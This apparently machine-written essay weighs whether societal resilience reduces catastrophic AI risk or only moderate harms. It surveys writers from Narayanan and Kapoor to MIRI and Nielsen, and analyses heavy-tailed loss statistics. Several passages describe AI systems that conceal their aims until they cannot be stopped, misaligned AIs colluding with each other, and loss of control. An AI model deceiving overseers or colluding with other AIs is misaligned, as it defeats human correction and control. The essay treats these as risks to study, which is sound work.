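# Does Societal Resilience Reduce Catastrophic AI Risk, or Only Moderate Harms?

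## The claim that resilience covers only moderate harms

Societal resilience to artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to the harms that advanced AI systems cause. Examples include spam filters, vaccine stockpiles, bank refunds for fraud victims and backup power in hospitals. These measures change the society around the AI, whereas prevention means keeping anyone from building, releasing or spreading dangerous AI capabilities. Researchers promote resilience partly because they doubt that prevention alone will work. Critics accept that resilience reduces frequent, bounded harms but argue that it does little about rare, extreme ones, which may matter most.

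Two cases make the complaint concrete: a wave of AI-assisted fraud and an engineered pandemic.

The FBI's 2025 report on internet crime was the first of its yearly reports to give a separate figure for AI-related scams. It listed 22,364 complaints and losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 a complaint (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). Scammers used AI to make fake social profiles, cloned voices and identity documents. Losses on that scale can ruin a household, but they do not threaten a country, and a country can do a good deal about them. Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund people whom criminals trick into transferring money, up to £85,000 each. Phoebe Seers reported for Reuters in 2026 that no other country has such a mandate.

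The British figures cover fraud of every kind, with or without AI. UK Finance (2026), the trade body of the country's banks, reported that in 2025 the industry stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud (payments the account holder never approved), roughly 70 per cent of what criminals attempted, and lost £703.4 million to it. Losses to scams in which the victim makes the payment rose 19 per cent to £576.4 million, and banks returned 61 per cent of that. A refund helps the victim, but the stolen money still reaches organised crime. Every layer of defence lets some fraud through, and criminals change their methods when a layer improves. Still, the banks see several million cases a year, which is more than enough to learn from, and after a bad year they can still try something else.

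In the engineered pandemic, someone uses an AI system's help to make and release a pathogen. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Resilience can help here too. Detection networks can pick up the pathogen early, health authorities can trace contacts and impose quarantines, and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics can shorten the emergency. But responders would not have several million earlier cases to learn from, deaths cannot be reversed, and the damage may multiply while the response is still being organised.

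The two cases sit in different parts of the distribution of harms AI might cause over the next ten years, which gives a probability for each size of harm, from the trivial to human extinction. The smallest harms need no organised response. The moderate middle contains harms, such as fraud, that are serious enough to need a response but bounded, and frequent enough to learn from. The tail contains the rarest and most severe outcomes. The same type of event can fall in different parts of the distribution. A manufactured virus that health authorities contain after forty cases is a moderate harm, while the same virus loose in every large city is in the tail. Much of the disagreement over resilience is about how often it could contain such a virus that early.

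### What counts as resilience

The formula "resist, absorb, recover, adapt" comes from Bengio and colleagues, who sort measures by how they help a society deal with a shock. Resistance lowers the likelihood or severity of the shock before it occurs. Absorption keeps critical functions running during it, recovery restores normal life afterwards, and adaptation makes the society less vulnerable next time. Against cyberattacks, for instance, an organisation can require a second proof of identity at login (resist), divide its network so that an infection stays in one part (absorb), rebuild from offline backups (recover) and report incidents to a body that learns from them (adapt).

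Bengio and colleagues judge current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are not, and the examples they list come from emergencies that did not involve AI. Their table of measures has rows for biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, and synthetic media and manipulation, but none for loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The nearest entry is a general one about keeping a human in the loop when AI systems fail.

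Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give the idea a tighter shape. They describe the path from an AI system to damage as a chain of five steps: development of a capability, its diffusion to users, its use, an initial harm and the wider impact. Measures that act on development or diffusion they call capability-modifying, and these correspond closely to prevention. Adaptation takes as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread, and acts on the rest of the chain in three ways:

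- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly.
- Defence lowers the chance that the use leads to an initial harm.
- Remedy limits what follows from that harm.

Their running example is spear phishing against an arms manufacturer. Spear phishing uses deceptive messages written for one particular person, which AI can now produce in bulk. The company can make its staff's names and contact details hard to find (avoidance), train them and restrict access to its most sensitive files (defence), and plant false documents on its servers so that thieves cannot trust what they steal (remedy). In this scheme, resilience is a society's capacity to repeatedly identify a risk, choose responses like these, carry them out and measure the effect.

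*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plainer account of the same ideas by one of the paper's authors, offers road safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and a change in attitudes to drink-driving. This success also fits the critics' view, because societies learned to make driving safer over decades, from a very large number of separate crashes, none of which endangered society as a whole.

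Bernardi and colleagues also apply their scheme to a more dangerous scenario, gradual loss of control. Companies, ministries and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, until nobody can effectively oversee the important ones. Avoidance here means rules against automating certain high-stakes decisions. Defence includes human sign-off, audits and protection for whistleblowers. For remedy, they propose that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as antitrust agencies act against companies. This assumes that the agencies still have the power to do so. They use the scenario to illustrate the scheme, without claiming that the particular measures have merit. They also warn that some risks may do permanent damage if a pathway to harm goes unchecked even temporarily.

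### The border with prevention

Firms that make DNA to order can screen each request and refuse sequences that would help to build a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues classify this screening as resistance, which they count as part of resilience. In Bernardi and colleagues' scheme it is avoidance, because the AI keeps all its capabilities but the would-be attacker cannot get a material they need. Yet when screening works, it prevents the outbreak, so there is nothing to absorb or recover from.

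Many definitions treat resilience as coping, and anyone who uses one would classify such a measure as something else. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) acknowledges that the term is controversial and adopts a definition of resilience as the ability of communities "to cope with external stresses and disturbances". Even the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves out "resist" and includes only absorbing, adapting and recovering.

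The distinction between resilience and prevention is also unclear for measures aimed at AI systems and their developers. Bengio and colleagues list outside audits before a model's deployment among their resistance measures, but an audit that persuades a company to hold a model back would ordinarily count as prevention. Bernardi and colleagues' defences against loss of control include heavy investment in making AI systems act as people wish, which changes the AI even though adaptation was supposed to leave it alone.

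A little arithmetic shows why this matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of the ways AI could end civilisation, separates the probability that a catastrophe happens, *p*, from the probability *Q* that humanity escapes an existential outcome (extinction, or a loss from which it never recovers) once the catastrophe has happened. The risk of an existential outcome by this route is then

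*p* × (1 − *Q*).

In an illustration with invented figures, an engineered pandemic of catastrophic size has a 2 per cent chance of occurring (*p*), and humanity has a 75 per cent chance of coming through it (*Q*). The existential risk is then 0.5 per cent. If resilience means only coping, it can only raise *Q*, and raising *Q* to 80 per cent lowers the risk to 0.4 per cent. If resilience also includes DNA screening, it can lower *p* too, and halving *p* alone lowers the risk to 0.25 per cent.

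That last step assumes that the attacks screening stops are, on average, as dangerous as the ones it misses. Suppose it stops only clumsy attackers, whose pandemics humanity would have survived anyway. Then *p*, the chance of catastrophe, still falls by half to 1 per cent, but *Q* drops to 50 per cent, so the existential risk stays at 0.5 per cent. This is the critics' complaint, and it applies whether or not screening counts as resilience.

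Whether resilience reduces catastrophic risk depends partly on how resilience is defined. Under a narrow definition, any measure that stops a pandemic from starting counts as prevention, and resilience covers only what happens after one starts. A wider definition, which includes resisting a shock, allows a fairer test. If a critic's argument depends on classifying DNA screening as prevention, it provides no evidence about pandemic risk.

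### Four premises

With the terms fixed, the critics' claim comes apart into four premises:

1. Most of the expected harm from AI lies in the tail.
2. Resilience loses its effect as severity grows.
3. Extreme events do not grow out of lesser ones that resilience would stop.
4. The tail should therefore decide strategy, and resilience should not lead it.

Expected harm, in premise 1, is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Suppose AI accidents are certain to kill 100 people every year, and each year there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that kills 100 million. The accidents contribute 100 expected deaths a year and the unlikely event contributes 100,000. A policy that eliminated the accidents but did nothing about the event would reduce expected deaths by about a thousandth. Whether the actual harms of AI are distributed this way is an empirical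 question, and the answer depends on how quickly probability falls as harm gets larger.

Premise 2 is more doubtful than the fraud and pandemic cases suggest. Risk researchers have sometimes favoured resilience specifically for unlikely, catastrophic threats. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, compared it with conventional risk analysis and management and found the two comparably suitable. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes an argument specific to AI. Stopping a system that has escaped control might require a government to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure, greatly harming its own population. The better a country can withstand such a shutdown, the more willing its leaders will be to order one in time. Resilience would then lower existential risk without acting on the AI itself. The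 argument depends on how leaders would behave in an emergency that no country has yet faced, so it is a reason to doubt premise 2 but falls well short of refuting it.

Premise 3 is important because resilience could be useless against a full-grown catastrophe and still make catastrophes rarer by catching them while they are small. The premise looks sound for fraud, since no number of phishing emails will cause a pandemic. It looks much weaker for pandemics themselves, since every outbreak passes through a stage with few patients. An AI that concealed its aims until it could no longer be stopped might cause no smaller event to catch first.

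Premise 4 gives advice, so it needs more support than the other three premises, which state facts. It requires a judgement about how far small probabilities of enormous loss should outweigh harms that are happening now, and a workable alternative to prioritise over resilience. Bernardi and colleagues argue that prevention will become less feasible as AI gets cheaper to make. By one estimate, the computing for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people become able to build a dangerous system, it gets harder to stop them all, and a strategy that relies on stopping them could leave society with no protection against rare but enormous losses.

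The critics' conclusion depends on all four premises. If premise 1 is false, moderate harms matter more than the critics think, and resilience works best against those harms. If premise 2 or premise 3 is false, resilience also helps against catastrophic harms. People who write about AI risk accept different combinations of the premises, often because they divide that risk by severity in different ways. Evidence for one premise has little bearing on the others, so each needs to be tested separately.

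## How each side divides AI risk by severity

Hardly anyone in this debate sorts AI risk by size alone. A pandemic that kills a million people is far less severe than one that kills everybody, but most writers would ask the same questions about both: how fast the pathogen spreads, who or what released it, and whether anyone can still stop it. Much of the apparent dispute about severity is therefore about speed, source and whether control is feasible. The two sides often agree on how bad the worst outcome would be, but disagree about which of these features separates it from the harms a society can absorb.

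### Resilience for harms of every size

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the broadest case for resilience. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform economies over decades, because organisations take that long to reorganise around a new technology, and they expect people to stay in control of it. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, which in effect rejects the critics' division of risks by severity. Their idea of resilience includes both limiting the damage when harm occurs and lowering the chance that a shock leads to harm. One such shock would be the release of a powerful open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify.

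Narayanan and Kapoor argue against nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI capabilities in few hands by restricting release, access or hardware. Governments might license developers, control chip exports or ban open-weight models. They object that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that training costs keep falling. They also think restriction makes a society brittle, because when many applications depend on one company's model, a flaw in that model affects all of them. They compare this to the worms that spread among Windows computers in the 2000s.

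In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor developed this argument in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their economic forecast but thought the dangers of AI justified extraordinary government action. Nonproliferation, they wrote, "relies on a single chokepoint", whereas resilience spreads defences across society. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and governments could enforce it to some extent only because bombs need enriched uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such physical bottleneck for AI. By their estimate, publicly available capabilities trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most, so restricting the most advanced models would delay the spread of their capabilities only by that long. A longer delay would require governments to restrict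 open-weight models, then paid access to capable models, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. If a breakthrough then made training much cheaper, the restrictions would fail and few other defences would be in place.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for resilience comes mainly from cybersecurity. Automated tools that anyone could download have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. For biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an attacker who has the information still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that society can intervene at each of those points. Because such measures work regardless of where an attack comes from or whether the attacker used AI, they also help against diffuse threats, which have no single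 source for a government to restrict.

They admit that the earlier transition was rough. For a time, teenagers could take down the biggest shopping sites and search engines, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals and power grids to face real risk from AI. But all of these harms are moderate. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage, yet the computers were restored, and engineers could study one outbreak before the next. The record shows that defenders can catch up after a bad start, but that would help little if the early harm were already catastrophic.

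Narayanan and Kapoor say they aim to describe "what we view as the median outcome", the middle one if all possible futures were ranked from best to worst. A median doesn't show how bad the worst outcomes are. With eleven equally likely futures, the sixth is the median whether the eleventh is a recession or human extinction. A reader could therefore accept their forecast entirely and still hold the critics' first premise, that most of the expected harm lies in the tail.

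They have a separate argument for giving less attention to catastrophic misalignment. Misalignment means that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They call its catastrophic form a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. They consider nuclear war different because no measurement made now will reveal whether it will happen.

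Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risk from misalignment might be zero because organisations hand a system important decisions only after it has handled lesser ones reliably. A robot that steals paperclips when sent to buy them would not get to run a factory. An AI that behaves well until it has power would pass such tests, but they treat this kind of deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on, with AI's help. They add that probability estimates for AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to guide policy.

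Narayanan and Kapoor do draw a line in their recommendations, at the point where humans might no longer be able to control AI. They think the world is unlikely to cross it in the period they describe. Most of the resilience measures they propose, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protection, would help whatever AI turns out to be. Exceptions such as open model releases and a diversity of regulators would help if AI is a normal technology, but might make it harder to control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. They also accept that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence.

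### Defence first, with a pause in reserve

Vitalik Buterin, cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, shares the preference for defence but takes superintelligence far more seriously. He set out his position in a November 2023 essay, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin's programme, defensive accelerationism or d/acc, would speed up technologies that favour defence over attack and that spread power instead of concentrating it. The original essay covered physical, biological, cyber and information defence.

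Buterin's follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), illustrates what this could achieve with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Monitoring of waste water and social media has stopped two earlier outbreaks. This time a virus gets through, but buildings filter their air and people carry pocket devices that can detect it. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home when they test positive. These measures and the filtered air bring the average number of people each patient infects below one, and the outbreak is over two months later. Twenty years earlier, the same disease might have been five times worse than Covid. The story is fiction with invented numbers, but it shows how resilience could matter most for a severe threat, by limiting a potentially catastrophic virus to moderate harm.

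Defences of this sort take years to build, which was the basis of the criticism Buterin found most compelling. AI safety researchers told him that d/acc might be fine if the world had fifty years to prepare. But they said artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, could be three years away, and superintelligence another three. In that case, accelerating the good technologies would not be enough, and someone would also have to slow the dangerous ones. Buterin acknowledged that his 2023 essay made only vague appeals on this point. He considered two further measures in case the risk is high and perhaps five years remain.

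One is legal liability, so that people can sue for the damage AI causes. He would start with users, who decide what an AI does and, if liable, would prefer tools that stay under their direction. Some users are anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to developers and to companies that offer AI as a service. More unusually, he would make the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over, for example by hacking, and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. Every operator of a data centre or a biology laboratory would then have a financial reason to secure it, so the law would in effect make society more resilient.

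The other measure, for use if liability seems too weak, is a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. In one version, makers of industrial AI hardware would build in a chip that lets the machine run only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would not name particular machines, so nobody could authorise one machine without authorising all. Consumer devices would be exempt. Until someone withheld a signature, the arrangement would barely burden developers. Buterin thinks that if a dangerous system appeared, having ten to a hundred times less computing power could decide whether it won a fast conflict with the people trying to stop it.

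Buterin's view of the danger makes the pause more important than liability, because he thinks militaries are the most likely cause of a superintelligence disaster and concedes that liability would not reach them. The hardware pause might reach them, since it would be hard to exempt a particular owner, but governments would first have to accept it for their own armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust chokepoints of this sort. Buterin accepts one because he thinks AI's quality depends heavily on computing power, which is the kind of physical bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor say AI lacks.

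Buterin calls both measures "only temporary stopgaps". He expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years, so a pause is useful only if society uses the time to build something lasting, which for him again means defence. He lists the ways an AI might take over the world and pairs each with a remedy: cyber-defence if it hacks computers, biological defence if it releases a plague, and information defence if it manipulates people. He therefore accepts that the most extreme risks need a separate measure when time is short, but not that defence is useless against them. In July 2025 he returned to the question of whether defences could hold against a hostile superintelligence.

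### Prevention for what control cannot reach

The most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group whose members expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. They think the resulting systems would be able to do most of what Narayanan and Kapoor assume AI cannot do.

The AI Futures Project objects above all to treating speculative risks as a separate category, and first questions whether the category makes sense. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would put the probability of a nuclear war, an asteroid strike or an AI catastrophe at either 0 or 100 per cent, and everyone else lacks some of the facts in all three cases. Forecasts of nuclear war do not converge on one figure. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were 16 per cent or lower,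 and another quarter were 40 per cent or higher. Two sets of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Some risks that Narayanan and Kapoor do want policymakers to address are also uncertain. For example, nobody is sure whether AI will weaken or strengthen social trust. The AI Futures Project grants that AI catastrophe is harder to estimate than nuclear war, but regards this as a difference of degree.

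The group's members argue that even if the category made sense, it would be a mistake to give speculative risks low priority, because being very unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it were safe. Their example is Covid. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new virus. Some people extrapolated its growth in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others replied that this required unproven assumptions, such as equally fast spread outside China, and that very bad scenarios rarely come true. The extrapolators were right, and governments that waited for proof had less time to prepare.

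The argument about coherence succeeds against a sharp boundary between speculative and ordinary risks. The Covid argument is weaker because it relies on one alarm that proved justified, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions one that did not, the Halley's Comet scare of 1910. The AI Futures Project also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly tell policymakers to neglect speculative risks, and that they propose measures that would help in any future and a willingness to change course later. The two sides still disagree about whether there would be time to change course once the evidence arrived. Waiting for evidence is reasonable if one expects decades of gradual change, but not if one expects a few years of self-improving AI.

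The AI Futures Project draws its dividing line by how capable the AI is. Its members support control methods such as auditing and monitoring while AI is near human level, and in their scenario a mediocre control system gives humanity some of the time it needs. They think comparisons with email filters no longer hold beyond that level. They borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password protects against ordinary criminals but not against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Intelligence agencies have excellent cybersecurity but still worry about the loyalty of their own staff. For AI, the equivalent of checking loyalty is alignment, the work of making systems reliably pursue what people intend.

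Their strongest argument against relying on AI for defence is that if the attacker's AI and the defender's AI are both misaligned, "then there is no defense". The two systems might make a deal with each other. A footnote adds that defence might be possible if some AIs stayed trustworthy, but the group fears that all of them will be misaligned without a concerted effort. The argument therefore depends on every system being misaligned, because any that were not could still help to contain the others.

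The group also disputes the argument about brittleness. A government that had to enforce sanctions against foreign terrorists quickly would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies, and AI that has spread widely may likewise be harder to govern in an emergency. The group's members still call Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies", and the two sides agree on transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation.

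The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, goes further. Its best-known figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. They want governments to halt its development worldwide. They draw the line at the creation of such a system because they believe humanity would not get a second attempt.

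Critics who share this fear sometimes add that resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. This is true of recovery, because nobody would be left to recover. If nobody can survive a catastrophe, *Q*, the chance of coming through it, is zero, and only *p*, the chance that it happens, matters. But resilience in the wider sense includes resistance, which can lower *p*, for instance by securing the computers and laboratories a hostile AI would need. To dismiss resistance too, critics have to show that such an AI would get past every defence and cause extinction, but here they only assume it.

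### Positions that cross the line

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, argued that resilience becomes more important as AI risk grows more severe, systemic and transmissible. The view that resilience suits only moderate harms implies the opposite, that its value falls as the risk gets worse.

Jackson starts from Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another, failures combine in ways no designer foresaw and spread before operators understand them. AI agents, programs that take actions on their own, add unpredictable behaviour to such systems. Jackson expects damaging incidents to be permanent even if people try to prevent them, and he describes four futures that run from occasional small "fires" to a "firestorm" whose costs far exceed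 AI's benefits. In the mildest, most incidents stay within the firm that caused them, and resilience mainly protects profits. In the worst, damage spreads through supply chains, power grids and information networks, and a country that used AI carefully would still suffer from other countries' accidents. Measures that limit the spread could help, such as caps on how fast agents may act, manual backups for infrastructure, and the ability to shut down one system in a data centre without closing the whole site.

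Jackson illustrates the competitive stakes with two actors that gain the same benefits from AI, one of which keeps its costs 5 per cent lower. In an invented example with benefits of 100 a year, the less prepared actor has costs of 102 and loses 2 a year, while the other has costs of 96.9 and gains 3.1. If the less prepared actor's costs were only 20, the same 5 per cent would save the other just 1. Resilience therefore saves more when costs are higher, but only if it still removes the same share of the damage then, which the critics deny. Jackson applies the 5 per cent to his two middle futures and not to the firestorm.

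Jackson also leaves out the outcomes that worry the critics most, since all four of his futures stop short of global destruction or human extinction. He says this choice is not an argument against prevention or for ignoring the extremes. His paper is therefore evidence against a simple rule that resilience helps less as harm grows, at least up to near-catastrophe, but it provides little evidence about the most extreme outcomes. He does suggest that intermediate disasters could be steps towards extreme ones, and so give early chances to put protective measures in place.

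Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, takes extinction seriously but doubts that control over AI is the central problem. He thinks the danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, no matter who uses it. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that there may be a cheap, easily made technology capable of ending civilisation, which Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin". None is known, but a superintelligence that accelerated all of science might find one much sooner than people would have, and might help its user carry it out.

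Nielsen's example of such a user is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Some of its members were trying to bring about the apocalypse. According to one historian, the police found enough sarin to kill over four million people, but the cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that AI would supply the competence such groups have lacked. Safeguards inside the model may not stop this, because people can remove them. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made one open-weight model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

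On Nielsen's account, a perfectly obedient superintelligence in the wrong hands belongs in the catastrophic tail as much as one that disobeys. This undermines the idea that resilience can handle what people do with AI while prevention handles what AI does by itself. He also argues that alignment research can raise the risk, because it makes AI systems easier to sell and so speeds up their development. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that someone with instructions for a weapon still has to make and use it, and that these later steps offer chances to intervene. That answer holds for an AI that only gives advice, but Nielsen assumes one that can also build and operate things in the physical world, and his case depends on that assumption.

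He divides risk by time. He writes that responding to problems as they arise has worked for thousands of innovations and will work well for AI in the short term. He doubts it will work over the medium term, because AI may advance faster than institutions can adapt and some attacks are much simpler than the defence against them. He would still put more effort into governance and defensive technology outside the AI companies. He recommended Buterin's original essay in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* in 2023, and he now names d/acc among the approaches he favours. But he sees no "full through line" from this work to safety.

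| Position | Dividing line | Tool for the middle | Tool for the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Whether people can keep control of AI | Resilience | Resilience, with readiness to change course |
| Buterin | Time left before superintelligence | Decentralised defence (d/acc) | Liability and a soft pause on hardware, to buy time for defence |
| AI Futures Project | Whether AI is near human level or far beyond it | Auditing, monitoring and incident reporting | Alignment, regulation of leading companies and treaties |
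| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Whether anyone builds a superintelligence | Not its main concern | A worldwide halt to development |
| Jackson | Size of AI's costs relative to its benefits | Resilience, more valuable as costs rise | Outside his analysis, though he does not argue against prevention |
| Nielsen | Whether institutions can adapt as fast as AI adds power | Responding to problems as they arise | Governance and defences outside AI companies, with no assurance of success |

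## Heavy-tailed harm and the evidence that AI fits it

The critics' first premise, that most of the expected harm from AI lies in the tail, depends on how quickly probability falls as harm grows.

### The Pareto law

The usual description of a slow fall is the Pareto law, which takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. On a scale where the smallest harm is 1, the probability that a harm X is larger than x is

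P(X above x) = x^(−α).

With a tail exponent α of 1.5, about one harm in 32 is more than ten times the minimum, and one in 1,000 is more than a hundred times. Each time the size doubles, the probability of a harm exceeding it falls by a factor of about 2.8, whether the size goes from 10 to 20 or from one million to two million.

Under an exponential law, by contrast, the probability falls by a fixed factor each time a fixed amount of harm is added. An exponential curve with the same minimum and the same average harm, 3, as the Pareto curve above puts the chance of a harm above 10 at about one in 90, compared with one in 32 for the Pareto curve. But it puts the chance of a harm above 100 at about one in three billion trillion. Heavy-tailed distributions make extremes far more probable than an exponential curve or a bell curve does. A few dozen small harms might not be enough to tell which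 of the two curves they came from.

For a Pareto law with α above 1, the share of the expected harm that lies above a threshold t is t^(1−α). With t = 100, the shares are:

| Tail exponent α | Chance that a harm exceeds 100 | Share of expected harm above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 1 in 158 | 63% |

If the tail begins at 100, Premise 1 is therefore false at α = 1.5 and true at α = 1.1. If the tail begins at 10,000 or higher, the premise is false even at α = 1.1, because harms above 10,000 account for 40 per cent of the total and harms above a million for 25 per cent.

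When α is 1 or less, the formula no longer applies, because the expected harm is infinite. Each tenfold step up in size adds at least as much expected harm as the step before, so the total grows without limit. In practice, the average harm of past events keeps jumping upwards as the record gets longer and larger events occur.

It is hard to estimate α precisely enough to settle the matter. The standard error of the usual estimate is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of events. If α is really 1.3 and a researcher has 100 events, the estimate will typically fall between 1.05 and 1.55. At the low end of that range, events above 100 account for 79 per cent of total harm, and at the high end they account for 8 per cent. Few fields have records of 100 disasters, and the calculation assumes that the events follow a Pareto law exactly.

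### Black swans and dragon kings

A Pareto distribution includes rare extreme events, so anyone who has estimated α can put a probability on an event larger than any so far. But some extreme events do not follow the distribution, and the record of smaller harms is a poor guide to them.

A black swan is an event that the model leaves out. Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularized the term in his book *The Black Swan*. An AI catastrophe of a kind no analyst had imagined would be a black swan, and no estimate of α would have accounted for it.

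Didier Sornette, a physicist at ETH Zurich, studies what he calls dragon kings, extreme events that a separate mechanism makes far larger than lesser events would suggest. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled 174 nuclear power accidents since 1946 and found that the largest, at Fukushima in 2011, caused nearly 60 per cent of the total dollar damage. According to *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), a share that large on a pure Pareto curve corresponds to α = 0.4, which would already be an extremely heavy tail. The paper's tests suggested that the largest accidents were outliers even so. The suggested reason is that an accident escalates uncontrollably once the release of radiation passes a certain level.

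Losses from AI-assisted fraud could well be heavy-tailed, with many small thefts and a few huge ones. An AI that hid its aims until nobody could stop it would be closer to a dragon king, because no series of frauds leads up to it. Fraud losses therefore can't establish or refute premise 1 for such an AI, whether or not they turn out to be heavy-tailed.

### What other fields show

Researchers have fitted Pareto laws to several kinds of loss that AI might make more frequent. Their exponents are not always comparable, because some papers report the exponent of the probability density, which describes how probability is spread over sizes, while others report the exponent of exceedance, the chance that an event is larger than x. This section uses the exceedance exponent, α. Adding up the density beyond x lowers the exponent by exactly one, so a density exponent of 2.5 means α = 1.5.

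Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, wanted to know how often insurers should expect a cyber catastrophe, meaning a single event that costs $1 billion or more across many organisations. Only four happened between 2020 and 2024, too few to fit a curve, so they used an AI model to sort insurance claims from those years and identify more than 150 events that had hit at least two organisations. Because the claims did not give reliable figures for total economic loss, they ranked the events by number of victims, weighted to allow for years with fewer claims. All four catastrophes ranked in the top ten.

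The fitted exponent of 1.74 is a density exponent, so α is 0.74 and the distribution has no finite average. Using 1.74 as α would put only about 3 per cent of the expected harm above 100. One line of the published calculation uses 1.74 where it should have 0.74, but its result, that an event ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer, is correct for 0.74.

Henderson and colleagues reach a reassuring conclusion. They put the largest event in their data, the 2023 theft of data through a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit, at $2 billion. They estimate that a loss a hundred times larger would occur about once in 206 years, and note that insurers have recently withstood natural disasters costing over $200 billion. Their table also supports a less reassuring reading. Losses of at least $2 billion occur every 4.2 years, and dividing the threshold by the interval gives roughly $0.5 billion a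 year. The same calculation gives about $1 billion a year for losses of at least $200 billion, and about $2.2 billion a year for losses of at least $2 trillion, which occur once in 906 years. Rarer, larger events therefore add more to the expected loss, as they do when α is below 1.

The fit is less certain than these figures suggest. Refitting the curve to resampled data produced a spread around the 206-year estimate that was three times as large as the estimate itself. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the values follows a bell curve, fitted slightly better, though not by enough to choose between the two curves. Lognormal curves also have heavy tails, but their average is finite and their extremes are less probable. Henderson and colleagues add that people react to a spreading attack. During the destructive NotPetya computer worm of 2017, companies it had not yet reached shut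 down their machines. Such reactions would make the largest events rarer than the curve predicts.

Thefts from decentralised finance, meaning financial services that run as programs on blockchains, are a second case. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) analysed 601 technical exploits between 2016 and 2026 that an emergency pause or freeze could in principle have limited. Fewer than 50 of these accounted for about 80 per cent of the $9.6 billion lost. The paper reports a fitted exponent of about 1.33 but does not make clear whether this is the tail exponent, α, or the density exponent, which is α + 1. If it is α, the 50 largest thefts should account for about 54 per cent of the losses. If it is the density exponent, α is 0.33 and they should account for practically all of the losses. The actual 80 per cent would fit an α of about 1.1.

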